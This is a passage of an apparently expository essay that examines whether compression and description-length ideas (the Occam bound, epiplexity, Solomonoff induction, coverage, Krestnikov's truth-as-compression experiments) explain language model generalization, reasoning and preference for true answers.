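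Cellular automata illustrate the difference between structure and noise. Each one is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which gives periodic patterns, the loss dropped quickly to its minimum, so entropy and epiplexity were both small. Under rule 30, the loss never improved, which means high entropy and hardly any epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the model learned more of the pattern, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short to write down, so their Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't distinguish them this way.

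The most important case for generalization uses chess games. Finzi and colleagues wrote each game in two orders, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the position is harder because the model must infer how the pieces could have got there. With enough computation, putting the position first gave both higher loss and higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues report that reordering data can improve performance on different tasks even though the training loss gets worse.

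Someone who knew only the two final losses would have chosen the wrong order. Epiplexity therefore adds something to the statement that "the model minimizes next-token loss", although its simplest estimate comes entirely from loss curves. This comparison is not quite the equal-loss test, because the two models have different losses and predict differently arranged text. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about chess that doesn't help it with French.

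The measure may help explain why text is such good training material. Qiu and colleagues trained models on five billion tokens from each of several sources and found that the models learned more from text than from images, even though the images were less predictable. The models learned almost nothing from random strings, which were the least predictable of all.

The Occam bound compares models of the same data and favors a short model description. Epiplexity compares data sets for the same computing budget, and a long model description counts in a data set's favor. The two therefore don't conflict, but an advocate of the compression view who chose between them after seeing the result could explain a model's success whether its description was short or long.

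Storing less in the weights can also do harm. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of books, varying only how much preceding text the models could see. Performance on language understanding and on questions without supporting documents peaked at about 2,048 tokens of context and then declined. They attribute the decline to models having less need to store facts that they can look up in the preceding text. They prove that the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given loss never rises with longer context, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The weights can therefore hold less without hurting performance while the context is available, but the model then has less stored information to use when the context is missing. They did not measure description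 lengths, so their experiments support this explanation only indirectly.

### Simple in which language?

All of these arguments depend on the length of a description, which depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a programming language in which a single symbol stands for an enormous lookup table and addition takes a million symbols, so that the table counts as simpler than addition.

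The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg used this dependence to criticize a popular defense of Occam's razor in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). According to the defense, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives more weight to shorter programs, and its predictions converge on the truth for any source a computer could simulate. But the predictions converge in any universal programming language, and different languages make different programs short. Sterkenburg points out that the predictions converge because the predictor gives *some* weight to every computable source, so it would succeed in the long run even if its language made the true hypothesis look complicated.

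The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which says that switching description languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. For language models this constant can be negligible. If the translator is one megabyte (8 million bits) and the model trains on 20 billion tokens, switching adds at most 0.0004 bits per token. The theorem is less helpful for small data sets, which may be smaller than the translator. It also doesn't account for running time, so it doesn't guarantee the same bound for measures such as epiplexity, which depend on what a program can do in limited time.

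A better reply uses the Occam bound, which holds for every language fixed before seeing the data. Suppose we choose a language in which one symbol stands for a particular assignment of labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If Zhang and colleagues then draw random labels, the chance that they match that assignment is 1 in $10^{50{,}000}$. We can give the memorized labels a short description only by designing the language after seeing them, which violates the theorem's assumption. An odd language chosen in advance leaves the guarantee true but usually makes it useless, because the models that fit real data will have long descriptions.

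This moves the question to why ordinary languages and networks suit the data we have. In later work on statistical learning theory, Sterkenburg accepts a qualified argument of this kind for simplicity: simpler classes of hypotheses come with better guarantees, but only relative to assumptions we bring to the problem. Part of the answer may be that networks and ordinary programming languages share a bias toward simplicity. Lotfi and colleagues cite work by Goldblum and colleagues (2023), who found that language models assign higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, even when the models' weights are still random. This bias helps if the world also produces mostly such sequences, but no theorem about codes can establish that it does.

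In practice, the harder problem is that, whatever the language, researchers know only the length of the shortest code they have found for a network, not the length of the shortest one possible. Qiu and colleagues note that their receiver has to repeat the training, so the code for a larger network also takes more computation to decode. The same amount of computation might compress a small network further, for instance if a large network were used to encode the small one's training data. Qiu and colleagues' finding that larger networks are simpler at equal loss could therefore change with a better code for the smaller ones.

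## Does compression explain reasoning?

Sutskever's detective story is about prediction, but he made an argument based on compression in his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The Decoder reported on the talk in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* includes a transcript.

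Sutskever began by asking why learning to predict text should help a language model with the other tasks people want it to do, such as answering questions. Guarantees such as the Occam bound explain only why a model trained on labelled examples does well on new examples of the same kind.

Let $X$ be a huge file of ordinary text and $Y$ a file of examples of the task we care about. A good compressor $C$ should need no more bits for the two files joined together than for the two separately:

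$$|C(XY)| \;\le\; |C(X)| + |C(Y)|.$$

Suppose $X$ alone takes 1,000,000 bits, $Y$ alone takes 50,000, and the joined file takes 1,020,000. The compressor has found 30,000 bits of structure that the files share, so $Y$ takes only 20,000 more bits once $X$ is known.

The ideal compressor would store the shortest program that prints the data, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity $K$. No rival can beat it by much, because the program could always consist of the rival compressor plus the rival's compressed file:

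$$K(X) \;\le\; |C(X)| + |C| + \text{a constant},$$

where $|C|$ is the length of the compressor's own code. Sutskever describes this as low regret. Whoever uses the ideal compressor knows that nobody else could have got much more help with $Y$ out of $X$. The last step connects this ideal to real models. A neural network is a small computer and its weights are the program, so gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, is a search through programs. Larger networks can run more programs and should come closer to the ideal.

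The talk is about useful tasks in general. Its argument extends to reasoning only if the shortest program that produces human writing would also reproduce the reasoning that went into it. This seems plausible at first, because a program that can infer a conclusion from earlier text doesn't need to store the conclusion.

Sutskever conceded that one can explain the behavior of GPT models without compression, because they learn which text tends to follow which, and a repeating pattern in a document will probably continue. He therefore looked for support in images. In 2020, OpenAI had trained networks with up to six billion parameters to predict the next pixel of a picture. As their predictions improved, a simple linear classifier that used their internal representations recognized objects more accurately. The method reached 99% on CIFAR-10 and came close to the best unsupervised methods on the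 harder ImageNet collection. This is good evidence that learning to predict helps with other tasks, but it doesn't favor compression over prediction as the explanation. Sutskever also noted that his theory doesn't explain why a *linear* classifier should be enough.

### The shortest program for a proof

Suppose a text states a theorem and then gives its shortest proof, which is 1,000 bits long in some formal notation. The ideal compressor can replace the proof with a short program that tries every string of bits in order of length until one passes a proof checker. This program might have to try about $2^{1000}$ strings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the program still counts as the best compression of the text.

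A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it could never run such a search. Training therefore can't find the shortest program for texts like this one, and if one-way functions exist, no better method of left-to-right prediction can always compress such texts as well as the shortest program does.

The example also undermines the idea that the best compression reproduces the author's reasoning. The shortest program prints the mathematician's text by checking $2^{1000}$ strings, which is not how any mathematician found the proof. A compressor with limited time couldn't finish that search, so it would have more need for something like mathematical insight. The link between compression and reasoning is therefore more plausible for limited compressors than for the ideal one. But a limited compressor has no guarantee of low regret, except against rivals that it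 has time to simulate. Sutskever's argument relies on the ideal compressor for its guarantee and on a limited one for its relevance to reasoning. Measures with a time limit, such as epiplexity, at least concern limited compressors.

### Five thousandths of a bit

Reasoning may improve compression very little, as when a model infers the murderer's name in a detective story. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on an inference, such as the result of a calculation, and a model that can't make the inference needs 6 bits for that token. If it learns to make the inference, it needs only 1 bit. Its average loss then falls by 0.005 bits per token, perhaps from 2.000 to 1.995.

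Over a corpus of a trillion tokens, though, the saving comes to 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. If the machinery for making such inferences takes up 10 megabytes of weights, the minimum description length principle favors including it by a wide margin. Gradient descent also responds more strongly to tokens that the model predicts badly. If the model gave the correct token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. For a token that takes 6 bits to encode, $p$ is 1/64 and $1-p$ is about 0.98, while for a token predicted with probability 0.9, $1-p$ is only 0.1.

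Next-token training can teach a model to reason even though reasoning barely affects the average loss. Because this effect is so small, it is hard to tell from two models' losses which one has learned to reason.

### Is training a search for short programs?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to turn the comparison between training and program search into theorems. They start from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives a text $x$ a total weight $M(x)$ by adding up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. They then construct programs of this kind from a language model. Each program has four parts: the model's weights, the arithmetic code for $x$, the number of tokens to decode, and a random seed $s$ that the model uses to continue the text. Adding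 up the weight of these programs gives

$$\overline{M}(x) = \sum_{s} 2^{-\ell(x,s)} \;\le\; M(x),$$

where $\ell(x,s)$ is the length of the program for $x$ with seed $s$. Training shortens the arithmetic code, which raises $\overline{M}(x)$ towards $M(x)$. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates Solomonoff's prior. They also show that if one works out next-token probabilities from $\overline{M}$, the result is the model's own probabilities, apart from a factor that cancels.

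The weights are the longest part of each program, and the proof leaves them out of the count by building them into the machine that runs the programs. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, this removes 112 billion bits. The Occam bound doesn't allow this, because it holds only if we fix the description language before seeing the data.

Once the weights are removed, the log-loss is almost the only thing left to shorten. Two models with the same loss on a text get the same $\overline{M}(x)$, even if they work differently. The construction also doesn't require a Transformer, so it would apply equally to the program that only counts letters.

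Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that a rising lower bound need not approach the quantity it bounds. For example, a short program gives the digits of π substantial weight in $M(x)$, while a model that can only guess each digit contributes almost nothing. Zenil and colleagues note that Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes $M \approx \overline{M}$, which is the point in dispute. They accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method, but argue that minimizing log-loss doesn't require this, because the loss has no term that favors short programs.

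Solomonoff's predictor converges on the truth, with a total squared error that depends on the length of the true rule. Wan and Mei also infer from this that a model should learn fastest from examples it currently gets wrong. To test this, they gave four models ten labelled examples in the prompt, choosing either those whose labels the model gave the lowest probability or those whose labels it gave the highest. The low-probability examples led to higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. The largest gain was for a small Qwen model detecting spam, whose accuracy rose from 76.6% to 90.1%. For larger models, the gain was often under one percentage point.

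The result is useful but hardly tests the theory, since any teacher would expect a student to learn more from unfamiliar exercises than from ones the student can already do. The comparison was also with the most familiar examples, which may be worse than random ones.

Zenil and colleagues tested more directly whether language models predict by averaging over many hypotheses. They showed 26 open models sequences of digits produced by a known class of 177,591 small programs and recorded the probabilities the models gave for the next digit. If a predictor averages over many hypotheses and gives one of them a weight of 0.10, its total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most $\log_2(1/0.10) = 3.32$ bits, however long the sequence. They used as the hypothesis a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded this limit.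 The best model's total loss was 4.5 bits higher than the code's, the median model's was 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's was 128 bits higher. The models also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce.

The threshold of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.10. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a true mixture would if it gave the simple code a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which no fixed weight would explain. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how the biggest current systems would do.

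In another of their experiments, a statistical compressor called CTW predicted the next bit of a sequence much better than a Transformer did, so it could encode the sequence in fewer bits. But it was no better at finding the exact rule behind the sequence or at extending the rule to unfamiliar cases. Sutskever's argument would lead one to expect the better compressor to grasp the rule better too.

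A further difficulty is that the order of the data matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov complexity, a point that *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* attributes to a member of Sutskever's audience. If we swap two files, the shortest program for the pair needs only a brief extra instruction to swap them back. But a network trained on the same data in a different order may learn something quite different, as happened in the experiment with reordered chess games.

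Sutskever's later assessment also fits poorly with low regret. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If people learn more from less text, training leaves a lot of the text's value unused. One could answer that people also learn from their senses and inherit a brain shaped by evolution, so people and models don't learn from the same data.

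### Solving puzzles by description length

The strongest evidence that compression can produce something like reasoning comes from outside language modeling. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* presents CompressARC, a method that trains a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using that puzzle alone.

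The method looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program works in three steps:

1. It generates an array of random numbers, $z$, from a stored seed.
2. The network turns $z$ into probabilities for the color of every cell.
3. A second stored seed picks the colors.

The seeds have to be chosen so that all the known grids come out right, but the missing grid may come out in any way. If the shortest program captures the rule, it should fill in the missing grid correctly. The total length of the seeds is approximately

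$$KL\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) \;-\; \log_2 P(\text{known grids} \mid z).$$

The first term is the number of bits about this puzzle that the program has to put into $z$, whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ are learned in training. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. Finding the actual seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC minimizes this estimate of their length by gradient descent, which takes 2,000 steps and about 20 minutes.

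With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. A standard image network trained under the same restrictions solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024 on a different set of similar difficulty.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into nine boxes, and the color of each box depends on its position. During training, 14 of the 18 parts of $z$ lost all their information. The remaining four included the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched colors to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repetitions, one of the four necessary parts also lost its information, and the method then usually failed.

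CompressARC directly penalizes the length of the description, which next-token training does not do. In this puzzle the network soon reproduced the known grids almost perfectly, so most of the remaining pressure in training was to reduce the number of bits in $z$. The method relies on the idea that if two networks fit the known grids equally well, the one that needs less information in $z$ is more likely to have found the rule. The equal-loss test requires this kind of prediction.

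However, the description leaves out the network's weights. At 16 bits each, they would take about 1.2 million bits, whereas four pairs of 10-by-10 grids with ten colors take about 2,700 bits to store without compression. The researchers call the omission "somewhat reckless". They also built a good deal of knowledge into the network's design. It treats rotated, reflected and recolored puzzles alike, and it has special layers for operations such as shifting a shape by one cell. The researchers credit these layers with its ability to crop shapes and connect dots. The network can't count, plan, or repeat an operation many times. The standard image network had neither the special design nor the length penalty, so we can't tell from comparing 20% with 0.75% how much each contributed.

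### Asking a model for the program

We can test whether a language model has learned to find short programs by asking it to write them. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of bytes and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The length of any correct program is an upper limit on the list's Kolmogorov complexity, so a model can't get credit for a pattern that isn't there.

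Their main example is a list of 74 numbers that includes the run 110, 113, 116 and so on up to 173, followed by a new run that starts at 156. A language model with an arithmetic coder soon predicts the steps of three, but it needs 11 bits to encode the unexpected jump to 156. It encodes the whole list in 416 bits. A program can describe the run in steps of three with one 24-bit command, and the full program takes 320 bits. The uncompressed list takes 592 bits.

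The researchers tested whether models could write programs that print given sequences. They used recordings of speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, mostly in pieces of 128 bytes, and artificial lists with clear patterns. On the speech, text and DNA, programs by Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, failed 78% of the time, and those by OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 40% of the time. On the artificial lists, Llama failed about two thirds of the time and GPT-4o about half (the paper gives both 45% and 55%). A program that simply copied out the list would always have been correct. Some of the failed programs were too simple to reproduce the sequence, while others repeated the input in needlessly complicated ways.

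Yoran and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on up to a million pairs of programs and their outputs. It beat the much larger models by more than 40% on the artificial lists, and on short lists, it also beat a language model paired with an arithmetic coder. But it did poorly on real data, and training on more artificial pairs helped little.

These models date from 2024, and current ones write far better code, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what models can do now. But the two ways of compressing still differ, because a model can give good next-token probabilities for a sequence without being able to state the rule behind it. Short pieces of natural data are also hard for anyone to compress into a program, since the shortest program for 128 bytes of Wikipedia may be little shorter than the text itself.

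### Many attempts at the same problem

People often let a model try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. This changes which properties of its probabilities matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyze the case with a quantity they call the coverage profile. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the training data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. Then

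$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where the responses are drawn from the training distribution. This is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. If the model makes a good answer 1,000 times too unlikely, it will probably miss it in 100 attempts.

In terms of codes, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses whose code is at least $\log_2 N$ bits longer than it would be with the true probabilities. The log-loss depends on the *average* number of extra bits, whereas coverage depends on how often a response needs very many extra bits.

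In the following example, each of 100 problems has a single correct solution, which is also the only one in the data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the solution | 1/16 on every problem | 1/2 on 90 problems, $2^{-21}$ on 10 |
| Average log-loss per solution | 4.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Problems solved in one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Problems solved within 100 attempts | 99.8% | 90% |
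| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 0% | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, Model A does better, because Model B has practically no chance on ten of the problems. If Model B's probability on each of those ten were $2^{-31}$ instead, the two models would have the same loss, and Model A would still do better with 100 attempts.

Chen and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The models' divergence from the data, the part of the loss that training can reduce, kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. Choosing among saved copies of a model with a tournament designed for coverage also worked better than taking the copy with the lowest divergence.

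Next-token training still tends to produce good coverage. If a model makes a response $N$ times too unlikely, its loss increases by $\log_2 N$ bits each time that response appears in training. A model that does this for a large share of responses will have extra loss on many training examples, so some other model will have a lower total loss. Minimizing the loss therefore rules out models with very poor coverage.

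Coverage can be good even when the loss is very high. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 times and a model learns its frequency from 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the event never appears in them. If it doesn't, the model gives the event a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite because the event can still happen, even though the model fails to cover only one case in 10,000.

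Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For the model with the lowest training loss,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{A}{\log N} + B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how rich the class of possible models is, and both shrink as the number of training examples grows. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the responses. A bound based on the loss would, because small errors in the probabilities add up over a long solution. If the errors came to 50 nats (72 bits) over 1,000 tokens, the loss-based bound would call for about $e^{501}$ attempts to bring the uncovered share down to 10%. In the graph experiments, total divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but coverage stayed about the same.

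The theorem assumes that one of the possible models matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can have poor coverage on long sequences, and that limiting the size of each update fixes this. The training data must also contain good answers. If only 10% of the solutions it contains for a kind of problem are correct, a model can match the data well and still need many attempts to produce a correct solution.

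Researchers can learn something about reasoning from the coverage principle that they can't learn from average loss, and they can state the principle in bits. It is still a result about log-loss, and its proof uses probabilities throughout. Compression is another way to describe the result, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train reasoning models to work through problems at length and reward them when the final answer is correct. In next-token training, the data supply a response $y$ and the model has to give it a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes $y$ and a grader scores it. The two objectives are

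$$\text{minimize}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[-\log_2 \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{maximize}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Better reasoning can make a model worse at compressing human text, because a compressor has to reproduce the errors that a good reasoner should avoid. Suppose 10% of the published answers to some calculation contain the same mistake. A model that minimizes log-loss should make the mistake 10% of the time, and encoding the published answers with it takes an average of 0.47 bits per answer. Reinforcement learning might reduce the mistake to 0.1%. The model's accuracy then rises from 90% to 99.9%, but the average rises to 1.00 bits because the model now assigns too low a probability to the mistake.

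The compression view still helps explain where reinforcement learning starts. A reward can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes produces. With 64 attempts per problem, Model A in the table would find about four correct solutions to learn from on each of the 100 problems. Model B would need about two million attempts to find one solution to any of its ten hard problems. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's success over many attempts is a good guide to its performance after reinforcement learning. Even after such training, OpenAI's o1 was still better at producing likely answers than unlikely ones, as its base model's training objective would suggest.

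The reward's contribution is harder to attribute to compression. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers performs thousands of times as much computation as one that answers at once. This eases the limit on computing time that separated real models from the ideal compressor, and it lets a model search for a proof, try an approach and abandon it. Log-loss on a fixed text doesn't measure any of this, because the model only has to score text that is already written. Even Zenil and colleagues, who deny that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, treat the latest systems separately. They describe Fable and Astra as combining language models with symbolic methods, and consider such systems better, though still limited, candidates for discovering rules.

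### Whole systems in bits

One way to keep the compression view up to date is to change what does the compressing. *Agentic System as Compressor*, from June 2026, treats the model together with its tools, search and feedback as a single decoder. The sender and receiver share the whole system and a public description of the task, such as a question. The sender transmits only the extra bits that the receiver's system needs to produce an acceptable answer. The value of a tool is the average number of bits it saves:

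$$\Delta_{\text{tool}} = \text{average code length without it} - \text{average code length with it}.$$

When the receiver needs one exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding. When many answers would be acceptable, the sender can run the system with different random seeds until one produces an acceptable answer, then send that seed's number. Identifying one of 32 seeds takes 5 bits. If none of them works, the sender sends the answer in full. One more bit indicates which method the sender used. The sender also doesn't have to encode the thousands of tokens in a reasoning model's working, because the receiver's copy of the system can regenerate them from the seed.

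The paper reports small experiments with several components.

| Component added | Code length without it | Code length with it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that reverses text written backwards | 2.88 bits per byte | 0.74 bits per byte |
| A list of legal chess moves | 9.83 bits per move | 6.55 bits per move |
| A related protein as a template | 200.7 bits per protein | 116.8 bits per protein |
| Feedback from a checker on designed proteins | 403.0 bits per protein | 27.6 bits per protein |
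| Relevant documents for a question | 24.5 bits per answer | 6.2 bits per answer |

The method is most useful when the measured success rate would be zero with or without the tool. If a tool raises the chance of an exact answer from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-10}$, a few hundred trials would probably show no successes either way, but the code for the answer gets 90 bits shorter. The protein template is a practical case, because a model would almost never guess all the missing parts of a protein exactly.

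In other cases, the bits add less than they seem to. The checker raised the success rate for designed proteins from 68% to 98%. Under the paper's coding rule, a success takes 6 bits to encode, while a failure takes more than 1,000 because the protein has to be spelled out. The saving of 375 bits is therefore mostly the 30-point rise in the success rate multiplied by the number of bits a failure takes. In chess, the list of legal moves saves 3.3 bits per move by removing the probability that the model had given to everything else. It doesn't change the ranking of the legal moves, so a player who always chose the model's top-ranked legal move would play no better.

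The measure also leaves out the bits in the model, the tools and the documents, and counts only how much help the system still needs to reach the answer. A system that works out the answer and one that looks it up can therefore have equally short codes.

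## Does compression make models prefer true statements to false ones?

The internet contains contradictory answers to many questions, and nobody labels the true ones. Models trained on it often give the true answer anyway. One explanation is that true answers follow from a few rules, while people can be wrong in many unrelated ways, so true answers take fewer bits to store. If so, a model should lose its preference for the truth when the false answers also follow a rule.

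Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, derives this prediction from the minimum description length principle (MDL). Suppose a training text contains right answers from one system, $T_1$, and wrong answers from another, $T_2$. The total description length is

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i}),$$

where $a_i$ is an answer and $z_i$ records which system it came from. If 5,000 wrong answers are unrelated slips, each one of 16 plausible slips for its problem, recording them takes 4 bits each, or 20,000 bits. A consistent mistake, such as always expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$, needs only one short rule however many problems there are. Models should therefore filter out scattered errors but not a consistent false rule, and they should filter long false rules more strongly than short ones.

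Log-loss alone doesn't predict this. Suppose half the answers in the text are right, and a model gives the right answer probability $p$ and divides the rest equally among $k$ wrong ones. Its average code length per answer is

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{k}{1-p},$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/2$ for any $k$. A model that minimized its loss would match the frequencies in the text and have no preference against either kind of error. Raising $p$ to 0.59 would cost an extra 0.024 bits per answer.

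An ideal MDL learner could use the same even split, so the prediction depends on the further assumption that a network learns the more compressible system better and gives that system's answers extra probability. Krestnikov presents the argument as a heuristic, not a theorem about training.

### Each problem right once and wrong once

To test the prediction, Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, and in another the wrong solutions to each type of problem all contained the same mistake. For the main experiments, Krestnikov trained Transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch. Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

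The corrected measure of preference is the right answer's share of the probability,

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)},$$

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. A share of 50% is neutral, because right and wrong solutions are equally common. In the 86-million-parameter models, the right answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, the shares were 59.4% and 50.1%.

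Smaller models had shares below 50% against random errors, from 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 44.1% at 26 million. This doesn't necessarily mean they prefer falsehoods, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over wrong answers even if it has never seen them. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems without any wrong answers, the smallest still gave the right answer a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

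### Why comparing two answers misleads

Researchers often measure a preference for truth by pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training text give the right answer, and the other half are divided equally among five wrong ones. A model that simply matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. The right answer is more probable than each wrong one, so the model's pair accuracy is 100%, although it has no preference for the truth. A model that gave the right answer 20% and each wrong one 16% would also score 100%.

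When there is only one wrong answer, the same frequency-matching model gives the correct and wrong answers 50% each, so it ranks the correct answer higher in about half the comparisons. Pair accuracy therefore makes models appear to filter out random errors but not consistent ones, even if they filter out neither.

This artifact invalidated the most striking evidence in the paper's first version, from March 2026. Krestnikov had trained 3.5-million-parameter models on corpora with several false rules, one picked at random for each problem. Recording which of $N$ rules applies takes $\log_2 N$ bits per problem, so more rules should make the wrong answers harder to compress and strengthen the preference for the right ones.

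| False rules | Pair accuracy | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 38.7% |

A later version withdraws the first version's claim that the jump from one rule to two was the clearest sign of the mechanism. Adding a second rule also splits the wrong answers' probability in two, and the right answer's share stayed at 48%. The corrected figures are also only weak evidence against the prediction, because models this small showed no preference for the truth even when the errors were random.

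The first version also reported that the effect carried over to Wikipedia. Models preferred original paragraphs to ones with randomly swapped names in about 71% of pairs, but when the names were swapped consistently, they preferred the originals in only about 46%. The 71% figure has the same problem, since a name can be swapped for any of thousands of others. Krestnikov tried to correct it for paragraphs with a single name, which had 2,764 possible false versions on average. Even models trained only on the original paragraphs gave the true version a share of at most 5.6%, so the corrected measure couldn't detect a preference either.

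### Longer rules and predictable errors

Krestnikov ran a better test of whether models filter out long false rules more strongly than short ones. The test used models with 86 million parameters, which can solve most of the problems, and increased the description length of the false system in four steps. When the right answer was compared only with the wrong answer that appeared in the corpus, its share rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression view predicts. When it was compared with all possible wrong answers, its share did not grow with the length of the false system (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%).

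The first of these figures also fits poorly with the other half of the prediction, that the right answer should have no advantage over a single consistent false rule. The right answer's share was 55.6%, closer to the 59.0% measured against random errors than to 50%.

In a further experiment, the model could learn which error would appear. Each wrong answer differed from the right one by one of ten numbers in a fixed table, and a digit computed from the problem determined which number. If a model can't predict the choice, encoding it takes $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits per problem. Once the model has learned how the digit determines the number, encoding the choice takes no bits, so on the compression account the errors should become as acceptable as a consistent rule.

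Krestnikov tested this on new problems, using models with 418 and 474 million parameters built like Qwen3. The right answer's share was 56.8% and 54.9% against random errors, but fell below 50% against the predictable errors. It returned to about 50% when the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models learned less well.

This fits the idea that models favor the truth only over errors they can't predict. But MDL predicts a share of 50% here, not less, and Krestnikov notes that the models may only have become less confident of the right answer. They still gave the right answer about twice the probability of the wrong answer chosen for the problem, so they had not fully learned the errors. The two corpora also contained different problems.

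### What survives

The difference between random errors and one consistent rule remains after correction, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy against random errors was 87.4%, or 37 points above chance, while the corrected share was 9 points above neutral. The preference persisted with four random errors for each right answer, where the right answer's share was 36.1%, compared with a neutral share of 20%.

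When the errors were consistent, models preferred whichever rule most of the solutions used. The smallest models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used it, and in 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one wrong answer.

Results on new problems are less certain. The 56.8% and 54.9% figures come from problems whose right and wrong answers are equally long, so neither answer benefits from being shorter. Over all the problems, the 474-million-parameter model's share was 49.6%. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters reached only 51.2% even on the equal-length problems, so the architecture may matter. The paper reports that the effect replicated in models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, which were trained on less than half of their corpus.

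Nobody outside the project seems to have published a replication. The second corpus and the Qwen3-style models are useful checks, but they come from the same author and use the same kind of generated mathematics.

Small models trained on such problems can show that next-token training doesn't always favor the truth, but not how often consistent falsehoods survive in ordinary text, where a false rule appears alongside everything else people write. For instance, the sums of someone who consistently adds wrongly will conflict with shop receipts and bank statements. Krestnikov imitated this by adding calculations that checked the false results. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 61% in the largest. The size of the effect is uncertain because the corrected share was not measured, but a false rule takes longer to state when it needs many exceptions.

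### Voting without a preference

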